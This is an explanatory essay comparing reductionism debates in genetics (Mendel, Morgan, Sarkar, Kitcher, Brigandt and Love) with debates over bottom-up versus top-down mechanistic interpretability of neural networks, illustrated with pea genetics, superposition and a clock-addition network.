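# Ontological, methodological and epistemic reductionism in genetics and in neural network interpretability

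## What was the dispute over genes, and what is the dispute over neural networks?

Reductionism is a family of claims about how a whole relates to its parts. The claims concern what the whole consists of, how best to study it, and what explains it. Philosophers of biology spent much of the 1970s and 1980s debating one test case, whether the science of heredity that began with Gregor Mendel's peas had become a branch of molecular biology. Researchers are now having a similar argument about artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect every number inside it, but researchers disagree about whether studying those numbers will ever amount to understanding what the network does.

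### Genes

In the mid-19th century, Mendel bred garden peas and counted how many offspring showed each trait. One of the seven traits he followed was the shape of the ripe seed, round in some varieties and wrinkled in others. When he crossed a round variety with a wrinkled one, every hybrid seed was round. Wrinkled seeds returned in the next generation. Mendel's *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (2016 in English translation) reports 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel used "dominant" for a trait that appears in the hybrid and "recessive" for one that disappears in the hybrid and returns in the next generation.

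Modern terms make the count easy to explain. A gene here is whatever a parent passes on that makes the difference between a round seed and a wrinkled one. It exists in alternative versions, or alleles, in this case R and r. A pea carries two copies, one from each parent, and this pair (RR, Rr or rr) is its genotype. Its phenotype is what it looks like. Because R is dominant, an Rr seed is as round as an RR seed. When a plant makes pollen or egg cells, the two copies separate, and each sex cell has an equal chance of receiving either one. Geneticists call this segregation.

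An Rr hybrid therefore makes R cells and r cells in equal numbers. When these combine at random, a quarter of the seeds are RR, half are Rr (the R can come from the pollen or the egg) and a quarter are rr, so three in four are round. The round seeds look alike, but a third of them should be RR and have only round offspring, while two thirds should be Rr and have some wrinkled offspring. Mendel tested this by raising 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 193 produced only round seeds and 372 produced both kinds, a ratio of 1 to 1.93, compared with the predicted 1 to 2.

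Thomas Hunt Morgan and his co-workers, who bred fruit flies from 1910 to about 1930, tied this bookkeeping to chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell that come in pairs and separate when sex cells form. Genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, but paired chromosomes can swap stretches of material before they separate, which is called recombination. The farther apart two genes lie, the more often a swap comes between them, so Morgan's group could map a chromosome by counting flies. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* points out, none of this reasoning depends on what a gene consists of or how it acts. Morgan's group needed to assume only that a difference in the gene makes a difference to the fly when other genes and surroundings are the same.

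The molecular explanation of genes began to emerge in 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. A DNA molecule is a pair of long chains wound around each other. Each chain is a sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, A, T, G and C. A on one chain pairs with T on the other, and G pairs with C, so if the chains separate, each determines the sequence of a new partner, producing two copies of the original molecule. Stretches of DNA also serve as templates for a related molecule, RNA, and many RNA molecules serve as templates for proteins, with three bases for each link in the protein chain. On this account, two alleles are two different sequences of bases, and a change in the sequence can yield a protein that works badly or not at all.

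Biologists can now give nearly the whole chain of causes behind the wrinkled pea. The R gene codes for an enzyme that adds branches to starch. In the r allele, an inserted piece of DNA about 800 bases long interrupts the gene, as Sussmilch, Ross and Reid report in *Mendel* (2022). *The genes for all seven of Mendel's traits have now been identified* (2025), a post on the biology blog Sandwalk, describes the rest of the chain. Without the enzyme, the seed makes less starch and sugar builds up. The extra sugar makes the seed take in more water and swell, and when it dries it loses more water and wrinkles. One working copy of the gene makes enough enzyme to prevent this, which explains why round is dominant, a fact Mendel could only record.

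However, different genotypes can produce the wrinkled phenotype. In *Genetic Variation Controlling Wrinkled Seed Phenotypes in Pisum*, Rayner, Moreau and colleagues (2017) searched a collection of 2,792 pea lines and identified 15 wrinkled lines that lacked the insertion. Thirteen had a small deletion in the gene for a different enzyme involved in making starch, and two had neither defect.

By the 1960s there were two theories of heredity, one about chromosomes and crosses and one about molecules. Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That. A Tale of Two Sciences*, asked how the two are related and how the molecular theory illuminates the older one. Philosophers of science had taken an answer from physics. On the standard account, the laws of heat follow from the mechanics of moving particles, and many philosophers hoped that all the sciences would one day be connected in this way. Kenneth Schaffner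 argued in 1969 that classical genetics was moving toward the same kind of derivation. David Hull replied that nobody could match the basic terms of classical genetics to descriptions of DNA in the way such a derivation requires. Most philosophers who wrote on the question sided with Hull, and a minority has disputed their reasons ever since.

### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a sentence or an image, enters as a list of numbers. Units called neurons take in those numbers, multiply each by a weight, add up the results and pass on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The number a neuron passes on is its activation. Each layer of neurons feeds the next until the last one produces an output, such as a guess at the next word. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the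 activations vary with the input.

A training program, not a person, sets a neural network's weights. The weights start out random. The program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers therefore design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find those mechanisms.

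The methods that neural networks learn can be strange. One example from Sharkey and colleagues is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a twelve-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might add in the ordinary way and carry, but the network learned a method that uses a Fourier transform, which involves sines and cosines. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. On a clock, the 9 sits at 270 degrees from the top and the 5 at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and the 2 sits at 60 degrees. Sines and cosines can represent these angles.

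Researchers describe what happens inside a network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Many neurons respond to several kinds of feature, so researchers could not match each feature to one neuron, as they had hoped. A feature often corresponds instead to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons.

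One proposed reason for this untidiness is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features if their activations can be negative. The two activations are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and the features are three arrows of length 1 drawn from the center, at 120 degrees to one another. The distance of the point along a feature's arrow is used to check whether that feature is present.

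If one feature is present alone, its own arrow reads 1 and the other two read −½. Replacing negative readings with zero then gives exactly the right answer. If two features are present, each reads ½, so the check picks out the right features at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Three features can therefore share two neurons if they rarely occur together. But neither neuron stands for a single feature, so someone who studied the neurons one at a time would see only a confusing mixture.

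A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behavior. A common way to test such a proposal is ablation, in which researchers remove a component, typically by fixing its activation at zero or at its average value, and run the network again to see what changes. Geneticists use similar logic when they study mutations. The r allele in peas in effect ablates the starch-branching enzyme, and the wrinkled seeds that result show that the enzyme affects seed shape. But the enzyme's function is to help make starch, not to shape the seed, and researchers could not have learned this from ablation alone.

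Research on a network can start with its components or with its behavior. Bottom-up interpretability starts with the components and builds toward the behavior. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering and divide it into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, the researcher must revise the hypotheses or the choice of parts. The parts are hard to choose. Neurons are the natural candidates, but superposition is one reason to think they are the wrong ones.

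In top-down interpretability, a researcher starts with a behavior or concept and looks for its traces inside the network. To find out whether a language model represents truth, for example, the researcher might collect true and false statements, record the activations each produces, and fit a simple classifier, known as a probe, to tell the two sets apart. The method is quick, but a successful probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth in the collection, such as the length of the statements. Researchers also find only what they thought to look for, and few would have thought to look for sines and cosines in a network that does addition.

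The dispute over neural networks is mostly about how much bottom-up work can achieve. Supporters hope to explain a network's behavior from its features and circuits well enough to predict what it will do in new situations, or to detect signs of danger before anyone gets hurt. Skeptics expect this work to produce many facts about the parts but little understanding of a large model as a whole. The two sides do not always mean the same thing by "fully understanding" a network, so it is hard to judge which has the better case.

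### One pea and one network

Both disputes mix together three claims, which are easier to tell apart with a single pea and a single network in view.

A person may claim that a wrinkled pea is nothing but molecules and their interactions, and likewise that the clock-addition network is nothing but its neurons and weights and the calculations they carry out.

A person may also advise researchers to study the pea's DNA and enzymes to find out why it wrinkles, or to study the network's neurons and weights to find out how it adds.

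Or a person may claim that knowledge of the parts explains the whole. On this view, facts about molecules imply the facts of pea heredity or make them understandable, and facts about the network's weights do the same for its behavior.

Sahotra Sarkar and other philosophers of biology later gave these claims separate names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) notes that arguments for or against reductionism often mix all three.

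Kitcher shows that one can accept the claim about what peas consist of and still doubt that the molecules explain heredity. He takes it as settled that most genes are segments of DNA. But the faulty enzyme only partly explains why three quarters of the hybrids' seeds are round. It explains why an rr seed wrinkles, but not why a quarter of the seeds are rr. That proportion comes from the way chromosomes pair up and separate.

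Mendel found nearly the same ratio for all seven traits, 2.98 to 1 on average, but the molecular causes of those traits have little in common. In *Genomic and genetic insights into Mendel's pea genes* (2025), Feng, Chen and colleagues confirm that the seed shape difference comes from an interrupted enzyme gene and the stem length difference from a single changed base in a hormone-related gene. For pod color, they report a deletion of about 100,000 bases next to a gene that plants need to make chlorophyll. Someone who knew these molecular causes but nothing about chromosomes could not explain why the ratio recurs.

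Kitcher's example is the rule that genes on different pairs of chromosomes pass to offspring independently. He argues that deriving this rule from chemistry would bury a simple story about chromosomes under "a welter of irrelevant detail". He may be wrong, because a biologist who keeps asking what pulls chromosomes apart will eventually arrive at chemistry. But Kitcher accepts that chromosomes consist of molecules, so that fact alone doesn't count against his argument.

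Someone who studies the network can hold the same combination of views. Suppose she has a file containing every weight of the clock-addition network. She accepts that the network consists entirely of these weights and the rules for running them, and she can use the file to reproduce any answer the network gives. If asked why 9 and 5 make 2, she could print out every multiplication, correct to the last decimal, but the printout would contain no reference to a circle. She might reasonably conclude that the circle, rather than the multiplications, explains the answer. A supporter of the bottom-up program would answer that researchers found the circle by taking the network apart.

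## What are the three kinds of reductionism, and who distinguished them?

Ingo Brigandt and Alan Love distinguish ontological, methodological and epistemic reductionism in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, last revised in 2023. Someone who accepts that the clock-addition network is nothing but weights accepts ontological reductionism. She can still deny that a printout of the network's multiplications explains its answers, which means rejecting a form of epistemic reductionism. If she also thinks that taking the network apart was the best way to find the circle, she is a methodological reductionist. Other authors divide the subject differently, and some use the same word for different claims.

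### Ontological reductionism

Ontology is the study of what exists. Ontological reductionism about biology is the claim that each particular living system consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions. Brigandt and Love take this to involve supervenience and token identity.

Supervenience means that two things can't differ at the higher level without also differing at the lower level. If one pea is round and another is wrinkled, their molecules must differ somewhere. But two wrinkled peas can also differ in their molecules, as Rayner and colleagues found when they looked for wrinkled lines without the usual insertion. The biological properties B are thus a function of the physical properties P, written B = f(P), but many different values of P can give the same B. Supervenience can hold even if nobody can write f down.

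Whether supervenience holds can depend on how much of the world P covers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reductionism in Biology*, Brigandt and Love point out that a stretch of DNA is a gene because it can code for a functional product, and that this ability depends partly on other DNA and on conditions outside the DNA. One of two identical stretches could therefore be a gene and the other not, because their surroundings differ. Supervenience holds in this case only if P includes the surroundings.

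Supervenience alone is too weak to express the claim that an organism is nothing but its molecules. If every organism had a vital force, and no two organisms could differ in that force without differing in their molecules, supervenience would hold, but organisms would contain something besides molecules.

Token identity rules this out. A type is a kind of thing, and a token is one particular instance of it. Token identity is the claim that each particular biological process is identical to some particular physical and chemical process. For example, when one seed in Mendel's garden wrinkled, that event was a certain movement of water and other molecules.

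Type identity is the stronger claim that wrinkling in general is the same thing as one general kind of molecular process. Thomas Nagel (1998) illustrates the difference in *Reductionism and Antireductionism* with the shift key. On an old manual typewriter, the key raises the carriage. On an IBM Selectric, it turns a ball by 180 degrees. On a word processor, it does something else. Whenever one of these machines is in shift position, it is in some physical state, so token identity holds. But the machines share no single kind of physical state that one could equate with being in shift position. A defender of type identity could propose the list "carriage up, or ball turned, or…", but few physicists would recognize such a list as a kind of thing.

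Ontological reductionism requires only token identity. Brigandt and Love describe this weaker form as the default position among philosophers and biologists. Its traditional opponents were the vitalists, who believed that forces unknown to physics and chemistry govern living things.

Thomas Nagel states ontological reductionism as the thesis that everything consists of the same elements. A vitalist such as the anatomist Richard Owen could have agreed. In his lectures of 1837, which Brigandt and Love quote in their notes, Owen said that living and lifeless matter have the same ultimate elements. But he also thought that in living bodies a power distinct from gravitation and molecular attraction combines those elements in special ways. To exclude Owen's view, the thesis also has to cover how the parts interact.

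### Methodological reductionism

Methodological reductionism is advice about how to do research. In Brigandt and Love's version, the most fruitful way to study living systems is at the lowest possible level, and researchers should design experiments to find molecular causes. Changing a word or two can change how controversial such advice is.

Hardly anyone denies that taking a system apart is useful. Even Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist who spent years defending biology's independence from physics, accepted this, writing in *Is Biology an Autonomous Science?* that modern biologists do not object to analyzing processes into their constituents.

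Whether a lower level is the *most* fruitful one to study depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who wants to know why an rr seed wrinkles should look at the enzyme. Someone in the 1910s who wanted to know which genes lie close together did better to breed flies and count them, as Morgan's group did. The phrase "lowest possible level" makes the claim even more demanding, since taken literally it would mean studying peas at the level of quarks, which nobody recommends. Brigandt and Love's own examples go down only one step, from an organism to its cells or from a cell to its biochemistry.

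Some people go further and treat dissection as the only sound method. In an interview, Web of Stories' *Changing ideologies*, Mayr describes reductionists as holding that a complete explanation requires dissecting every system into its components, and those components into theirs, down to the smallest parts. Morgan's chromosome maps show that this is false as a claim about how biologists make discoveries. Brigandt and Love report another objection, from the philosopher William Wimsatt, that researchers who use only reductionist strategies make systematic errors because the strategies lead them to overlook relevant features. For example, a biologist who isolates a part usually holds its surroundings constant, and may then underestimate their effect. Wimsatt's objection applies only to using reductionist methods exclusively, and his remedy is to combine the search for molecular causes with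 the study of higher levels.

### Epistemic reductionism

Epistemic reductionism is the claim that people can use knowledge of a lower level to derive or explain knowledge of a higher one. Because deriving and explaining are different, Brigandt and Love distinguish theory reduction from explanatory reduction.

In theory reduction, the laws of one theory can be logically deduced from another theory. The standard account comes from Ernest Nagel (not Thomas Nagel), who published it in 1961. Hüttemann and Love describe his two conditions in *Reduction*. Connectability requires links, often called bridge laws, between the terms of the two theories. Derivability requires that the laws of the higher-level theory follow from those of the lower-level theory together with these links.

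Heat is the usual example. Consider N gas molecules in a container of volume V. Given some simplifying assumptions, the mechanics of moving particles relates the pressure p to the average kinetic energy E of a molecule:

pV = ⅔NE

The older gas law relates pressure to temperature, T, with a constant k:

pV = NkT

Nobody can deduce the gas law from the mechanical one as it stands, because the mechanical law has no term for temperature. The bridge law supplies the connection by equating average kinetic energy with a multiple of temperature:

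E = (3/2)kT

Putting this value of E into the mechanical law gives the gas law. A defender of a proposed reduction has to establish both conditions, so a critic needs to show only that one of them fails.

Even in physics, one theory often can't be strictly deduced from another. Newton's formula for the momentum of an object of mass m and velocity v is mv. In special relativity it is mv divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, the relativistic value is about half a percent larger. The two formulas are close at everyday speeds, but one can't be deduced from the other because they disagree. Sarkar, who defends Ernest Nagel's model in *Nagel on reduction*, therefore replaces logical deduction with a broader set of inferences that allow for approximation.

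Explanatory reduction requires only explaining a fact, a regularity or a mechanism by lower-level features, without deducing a whole theory. For example, the account of the wrinkled pea explains why the seed wrinkled by tracing it to an interrupted gene, without stating a law of wrinkling or deducing Mendel's ratios.

However, not every explanation in terms of molecules is reductive. Sarkar (1998), in *Reductionism and Functional Explanation in Molecular Biology*, asks why DNA contains the base thymine (T) where RNA contains a similar base, uracil. Cells spend energy making thymine from uracil, even though DNA would carry the same information with either. DNA probably uses thymine because the base C sometimes turns into uracil by accident. Repair enzymes remove uracil from DNA and put C back. If uracil were a normal part of DNA, the enzymes could not tell these errors from the uracil that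 belonged there. RNA doesn't last long, and a cell makes many copies of it, so an occasional error there does little harm.

This explanation involves only molecules, but it accounts for thymine by the benefit it brings. A benefit can explain why something exists only if natural selection favored the organisms that had it. Nobody had explained natural selection in physical terms, so Sarkar concluded that this was not an explanatory reduction. He played down the problem this posed for reductionism, because such explanations answer only questions about origins. He also thought that a physical theory of selection among molecules might one day replace some of them.

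### Where the three labels came from

In 1974, the biologist Francisco Ayala used the labels ontological, methodological and epistemological for the three kinds of reductionism. Paul Hoyningen-Huene called the distinction "well-known" in *Epistemological Reductionism in Biology* (1989). He took ontological reductionism for granted and devoted his paper to epistemological reductionism. He set the methodological questions aside, although he thought many of them interested working biologists.

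Ayala treated epistemological reductionism as a claim about theories, namely that the laws of biology are special cases of the laws of physics and chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, philosophers of science have often understood reduction in this way, as a relation between theories, and have sometimes been suspicious of talk about reducing things.

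Hoyningen-Huene cites Ayala for the distinction, along with David Hull in 1981 and Mayr in 1982. But Mayr distinguished constitutive, explanatory and theory reductionism. His constitutive reductionism is the same as ontological reductionism, and his theory reductionism is what Ayala called epistemological reductionism. His explanatory reductionism is the claim that the actions and interactions of the lowest-level components explain everything at higher levels. It has no counterpart in Ayala's trio, because it is not advice about how to do research and does not require deducing one theory from another. Mayr had no separate category for methodological reductionism.

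Mayr's later essay does discuss method, but under the term "constitutive reduction", which he applies to any dissection of a process into its constituents. He counts the successes of molecular biology as examples. The placement is odd because dissection is something a researcher does, while a pea consists of molecules whether or not anyone dissects it.

### Sarkar's scheme

Brigandt and Love distinguish ontological, methodological and epistemic reduction, citing a 1992 paper by Sarkar and referring readers to Thomas Nagel's paper for comparison. Neither paper contains those three categories. Sarkar's 1992 categories were theory, explanatory and constitutive reductionism, the same three as Mayr's. In his 1998 paper with the thymine example (not his genetics book of the same year), Sarkar writes that he took them from Mayr.

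The citation is still partly right. Sarkar's constitutive category corresponds to ontological reduction, and his explanatory and theory categories correspond to the two forms of epistemic reduction. Brigandt and Love's account of epistemic reduction is closer to Sarkar's than to Ayala's. But they can't have taken methodological reductionism, as a separate thesis, from Sarkar's three categories. Sarkar also could not have been the first to draw the older three-way distinction, because Hoyningen-Huene in 1989 described it as well known.

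Sarkar treated method as a separate question that one can ask about any of his categories. A historian can ask whether molecular biologists were trying to carry out reductions, and a philosopher can ask whether their explanations are reductions. Sarkar points out that the answers may differ because research strategies can fail.

He gives two examples. Max Delbrück, a physicist who moved into biology, inspired research on viruses that infect bacteria, hoping to find something that ordinary physics and chemistry could not explain. In the 1950s, several theorists tried to work out the genetic code from assumptions about the efficient storage of information, with little regard for chemistry. Neither approach was reductionist, and neither produced the result its proponents hoped for. Molecular biologists went on to give physical and chemical explanations anyway. Kenneth Schaffner had already argued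 in 1974 that molecular biologists were producing reductions without aiming at them.

Sarkar also used the categories to sort out the dispute over genetics. Wimsatt and Schaffner had both defended reduction in molecular biology, but Wimsatt meant explaining observed behavior by a mechanism, while Schaffner meant deducing one theory from another. Rosenberg meant only supervenience, which he had taken up in 1978, partly from Jaegwon Kim's work on the mind. Sarkar argued that the best-known objections, by Hull and Kitcher, depend on the absence of suitable theories and so do not count against explanatory reduction.

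He seems to be right about Hull, who pointed out that molecular biology provides mechanisms rather than the kind of theory Schaffner's model requires. He is less fair to Kitcher, whose complaint about irrelevant detail concerns the explanation itself and would stand even if someone found a suitable theory.

Thomas Nagel's scheme also differs from Brigandt and Love's, because it separates the question of whether an explanation exists from the question of whether anyone could grasp it. Nagel has a constitutive thesis and an explanatory thesis. The explanatory thesis is that everything that happens has an ultimate explanation in terms of the laws governing its basic elements. Suppose there were a complete subatomic explanation of how a pianist's fingers moved during a Beethoven sonata. No human could hold it in mind, and it would not tell listeners what they wanted to know. In Nagel's terms,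 someone can be an antireductionist about human knowledge while remaining a reductionist about the world. Brigandt and Love's epistemic reductionism concerns knowledge, so an explanation that exists but that nobody could possess has no obvious place in their scheme.

### Why "explanatory" sometimes means "methodological"

Some authors merge two of the claims that Sarkar wanted to keep separate. In *Esboço de uma taxonomia dos empreendimentos reducionistas* ("Outline of a taxonomy of reductionist ventures"), the philosopher Gustavo Caponi (2014) reports the usual three kinds as ontological or constitutive, theoretical or epistemological, and explanatory or methodological, which makes "explanatory" and "methodological" two names for the same kind.

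In *Reductionism in a Historical Science*, Rosenberg presents reductionism as a metaphysical thesis, a claim about explanations and a research program. He says that the advice about research follows from the claim about explanations. If only molecules can fully explain a pea, a biologist who wants a full explanation should look for molecules. Mayr also connects the two when he describes reductionism in his interview as the view that only dissection gives a complete explanation.

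The word "method" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a way of looking for an answer or a standard for what counts as one. Social scientists who call themselves methodological individualists demand that social events be explained by what individuals choose and do. Caponi reasonably classes this as explanatory reductionism, because the demand concerns the finished explanation. An individualist could begin with national statistics and still insist that the final explanation refer only to individuals.

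Treating methodological and epistemic reductionism as one claim leaves no way to describe Schaffner's molecular biologists, who arrived at reductive explanations without aiming at them. It also leaves no way to describe someone who finds the circle by taking the clock-addition network apart and then concludes that the circle, not the multiplications, is the explanation.

The table below sorts the labels by the question they answer.

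| Author | What does the whole consist of? | How should people study it? | What explains it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayala | Ontological | Methodological | Epistemological |
| Mayr | Constitutive | No separate label | Explanatory; theory |
| Hoyningen-Huene | Ontological | Methodological | Epistemological |
| Sarkar | Constitutive | A separate question about every category | Explanatory; theory |
| Thomas Nagel | Constitutive | No label | Explanatory |
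| Brigandt and Love | Ontological | Methodological | Epistemic, divided into explanatory and theory reduction |
| Hüttemann and Love | Metaphysical | Epistemological | Epistemological |
| Caponi, reporting the usual trio | Ontological or constitutive | Explanatory or methodological | Explanatory or methodological; theoretical or epistemological |

"Ontological", "constitutive" and "metaphysical" are nearly interchangeable here, but the meaning of "epistemological" varies by author. For Ayala, and in the trio that Caponi reports, it concerns the derivation of theories. Brigandt and Love's "epistemic" also includes explanations that involve no such derivation. Hüttemann and Love use "epistemological" most broadly, including research methods, even though Love also co-wrote the encyclopedia entry that puts methods in a separate category.

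### Caponi's objection

Caponi finds the three kinds useful, but he objects that they don't cover many accusations of reductionism. Evolutionary psychologists, for example, explain human behavior by the evolutionary past, without trying to explain it by nerve cells. Their critics still call this reductionist, meaning that it neglects learning and social surroundings. Similarly, Henri Atlan attacked the idea that everything is genetic because he thought its supporters were considering too few causes. They weren't disagreeing about higher and lower levels, since he too explained heredity mainly by molecules.

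Caponi proposes a list of five reductionist ventures instead:

- absorbing a theory into a more general one about the same level, as with classical physics and relativity;
- explaining something by a restricted set of factors at the same level, such as heredity by genes alone or society by economics alone;
- absorbing a higher-level theory into a lower-level one, such as the theory of evolution into an enlarged thermodynamics;
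- explaining higher-level facts by lower-level ones case by case, as molecular biologists do;
- explaining a whole by simply combining the properties of its parts.

He takes no position on whether any of these examples can succeed.

A defender of the trio can point out that Caponi himself says he is classifying ventures, not adding new meanings to the word "reductionism". One venture can involve several claims. For example, biologists who look for molecular explanations case by case usually assume that organisms consist of molecules, follow a certain research strategy and expect a certain kind of explanation. Unlike a list of ventures, the trio separates these claims. Most of Caponi's list also fits the existing definitions. Absorbing one theory into another is theory reduction, and the case-by-case and combining ventures are both explanatory reduction.

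Caponi's list improves on the trio by separating those two forms of explanatory reduction, because one can fail where the other succeeds. Brigandt and Love's notes give an example. Researchers studying a growth factor called EGF found that its interaction with its receptor depends on the cell the receptor is in, so nobody could predict what happens in a given cell just by combining what the two molecules do in isolation. But a biologist who worked out how the cell alters the interaction would have learned more about molecules, and Caponi counts that kind of knowledge as a step toward reduction. Two people can agree about this example and still disagree about whether "explanatory reduction" has failed, if one means simple combination and the other means any explanation in terms of molecules.

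The idea that genes alone explain heredity is harder to fit into the three kinds. A defender of the division can reply that the idea is about which causes matter, not about wholes and parts, so "one-sided" describes it better than "reductionist". This seems a good enough reason to keep the three definitions, but critics will go on using "reductionist" in their own way. A geneticist they accuse of reductionism in this sense doesn't answer them by pointing out that organisms consist of molecules, since the critics may well agree.

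## What makes an explanation in genetics reductive?

Philosophers of biology have argued mostly about epistemic reductionism, and since the 1990s increasingly about explanatory reduction. They therefore need a way to tell reductive explanations from other kinds. An explanation can mention molecules without being reductive. Sarkar, for example, did not count the explanation of why DNA contains thymine as a reduction, even though it mentions only molecules.

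In *Genetics and Reductionism*, Sarkar (1998) offered a test for whether an explanation is reductive. Kaiser (2012), in *An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology*, credits him with the first detailed analysis of the question and proposes her own conditions. The two tests differ on some ordinary explanations in genetics, including one that Morgan's group gave every time they mapped a chromosome.

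### Sarkar's three criteria

An explanation starts from a representation of a system, and the same system can be represented in several ways. A pea plant can appear in one explanation as a set of alleles and in another as a collection of cells. In the chapter *Types of reduction*, Sarkar argues that the choice of representation, and what the explanation must assume about objects and their interactions, matter far more than the explanation's logical form. His criteria for reduction therefore apply to the plant as the explanation represents it.

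Kaiser quotes the three criteria in full. In simpler words, an explanation meets the criterion of

- fundamentalism, if it takes its explanatory factors from a different realm than the one in which it represents the system, and the rules of that realm alone produce the result;
- abstract hierarchy, if it represents the system as a series of levels, and only things at lower levels do the explaining;
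- spatial hierarchy, if those levels are levels of physical part and whole.

A realm is a domain of things with its own rules, such as genotypes or molecules. The "fundamental" realm is whichever one the explanation treats as basic, so it need not be physics. The levels must also have some basis apart from the explanation. Otherwise anyone could invent a hierarchy to make a favorite explanation count as reductive.

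A spatial hierarchy is one kind of hierarchy, so an explanation that meets the spatial criterion also meets the abstract one. An explanation can therefore meet at least one criterion in five ways, and Sarkar distinguishes the same number of types of reduction. He regards three of them as more important than the other two.

A weak reduction is an explanation that meets only the criterion of fundamentalism. For example, a breeder might estimate that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation in height in a field of peas. The estimate attributes this variation to the genotype without assuming that the genotype has any structure. In another chapter, *Reduction and classical genetics*, Sarkar writes that genetics would be in a sorry state if such estimates were its only way to explain things.

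An abstract hierarchical reduction adds levels. The model for this type is Mendel's explanation of his peas, in which the levels run from alleles through genotypes to phenotypes. His explanation leaves out how the alleles produce the traits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one can say that R and r form the genotype Rr without thinking of Rr as a physical object with R and r as its parts. Mendel's explanation worked even though he had no idea where in the plant his factors were.

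A strong reduction meets all three criteria. People usually associate this type with molecular biology, and Sarkar's chapter *Reduction and molecular biology* (1998) describes it as explaining the behavior of wholes by that of their parts. Because genes, as physical objects, are microscopic parts of cells, a strong reduction in genetics almost inevitably ends in physics or chemistry. Sarkar has in mind the physics of large molecules, whose principles include the weak bonds that hold paired bases together and the lock-and-key fit between an enzyme and its target.

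In an abstract hierarchical reduction, genes do the explaining. In a strong reduction, biologists can explain the behavior of the genes themselves.

### Approximations

Applied strictly, the criterion of fundamentalism would exclude nearly every explanation in biology, because hardly any result follows from the rules of one realm without simplification. Geneticists who map genes often assume a penetrance of one, meaning that everyone with a certain genotype shows the trait. Molecular biologists often treat atoms as hard balls with definite surfaces, a picture that a physicist would reject. Sarkar allows such approximations but wants to know what kind they are.

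Francese and Folguera (2021), in *La propuesta sarkariana y el reduccionismo genético-molecular* ("The Sarkarian proposal and molecular-genetic reductionism"), list the questions Sarkar asks about an approximation. He asks whether the scientists state it openly, whether they could correct it in practice or at least in principle, whether they can estimate the size of the error it causes, and whether they have a mathematical or other justification for it. He also asks whether it holds only in some contexts and whether it assumes something contrary to fact. An approximation that does well on all of these questions is philosophically harmless.

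Penetrance shows how an approximation can do harm. If several people in a family carry the supposed gene for an illness but stay healthy, a geneticist can keep the explanation by saying that the gene has incomplete penetrance. This is sometimes true, but someone who can lower the penetrance to match the data can make a gene fit almost any family tree, and then the rules of inheritance no longer explain the pattern. Sarkar warns of spurious explanations of this kind, especially for complex human traits such as schizophrenia and depression.

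### One cross, explained three ways

Suppose a plant inherited the alleles A, B and C from one parent and a, b and c from the other. Each letter stands for a locus, a gene's place on the genetic map. A breeder crosses this plant with one that has only a, b and c, so that each offspring's traits show which alleles the first plant passed on.

Among 1,000 offspring, 100 have a new combination at the first two loci, either A with b or a with B, so geneticists say that these loci recombine in 10% of offspring. B and C recombine in 50 offspring, or 5%. Loci on different pairs of chromosomes recombine in about half of all offspring, so these three are evidently linked. Why do A and C recombine in 140 offspring, rather than in 150, the sum of 100 and 50?

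A geneticist can answer with a map, which at its simplest is three points on a line, with B between A and C. Assume that recombination on one side of B makes it neither more nor less likely on the other side. Geneticists call this the absence of interference. Recombination then happens on both sides in 0.10 × 0.05 of the offspring, which is 5 in 1,000. Those five plants have the combinations AbC or aBc. They count among the 100 and also among the 50, but A and C are still together in them, or a and c, just as they were in the parent. One therefore has to subtract them twice:

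0.10 + 0.05 − 2(0.10)(0.05) = 0.14

Of 1,000 offspring, 95 recombine only between A and B, 45 only between B and C, 5 in both places and 855 in neither, so 140 recombine in exactly one place.

This explanation meets the criteria of fundamentalism and abstract hierarchy. It derives the proportion of traits from rules about loci alone, and the loci and alleles lie below the traits in the hierarchy. It doesn't meet the spatial criterion, because the line need not represent anything physical. We now know that the line represents a chromosome, but Sarkar's criteria apply only to what the explanation itself represents.

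Researchers still reason this way to find genes. The textbook chapter *Linkage, Recombination, and Eukaryotic Gene Mapping* describes how Hillmer and his colleagues looked for a gene involved in pattern baldness. People tended to inherit baldness together with certain genetic variants on the X chromosome, so the researchers could infer that the gene was probably on the X chromosome too, without knowing how it affected hair.

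The loci fall on a line because the line on the map is the chromosome, and alleles recombine because paired chromosomes can swap segments. The map alone explains neither fact. A single swap between A and B puts A on the same chromosome as b and c. A second swap, between B and C, brings C back, so the chromosome reads AbC. The five odd plants come from these double swaps. Similarly, fruit flies have four groups of linked genes because they have four pairs of chromosomes.

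On a literal reading, the chromosome explanation meets all three criteria. Segments are spatial parts of chromosomes, chromosomes are spatial parts of cells, and rules about swapping segments produce the 14%. But the explanation contains no physics or chemistry, and by strong reduction Sarkar nearly always means reduction to molecules. He classes the explanations of classical genetics as abstract. The history gives some reason to doubt this classification. According to *Golden Generalities and Co-opted Anomalies*, a chapter on early disputes over linkage mapping, by 1922 the mechanics of chromosomes had given genetics a predictive power to rival that of classical mechanics. Sarkar can answer that the calculation gives the same result without any reference to chromosomes, as it did above.

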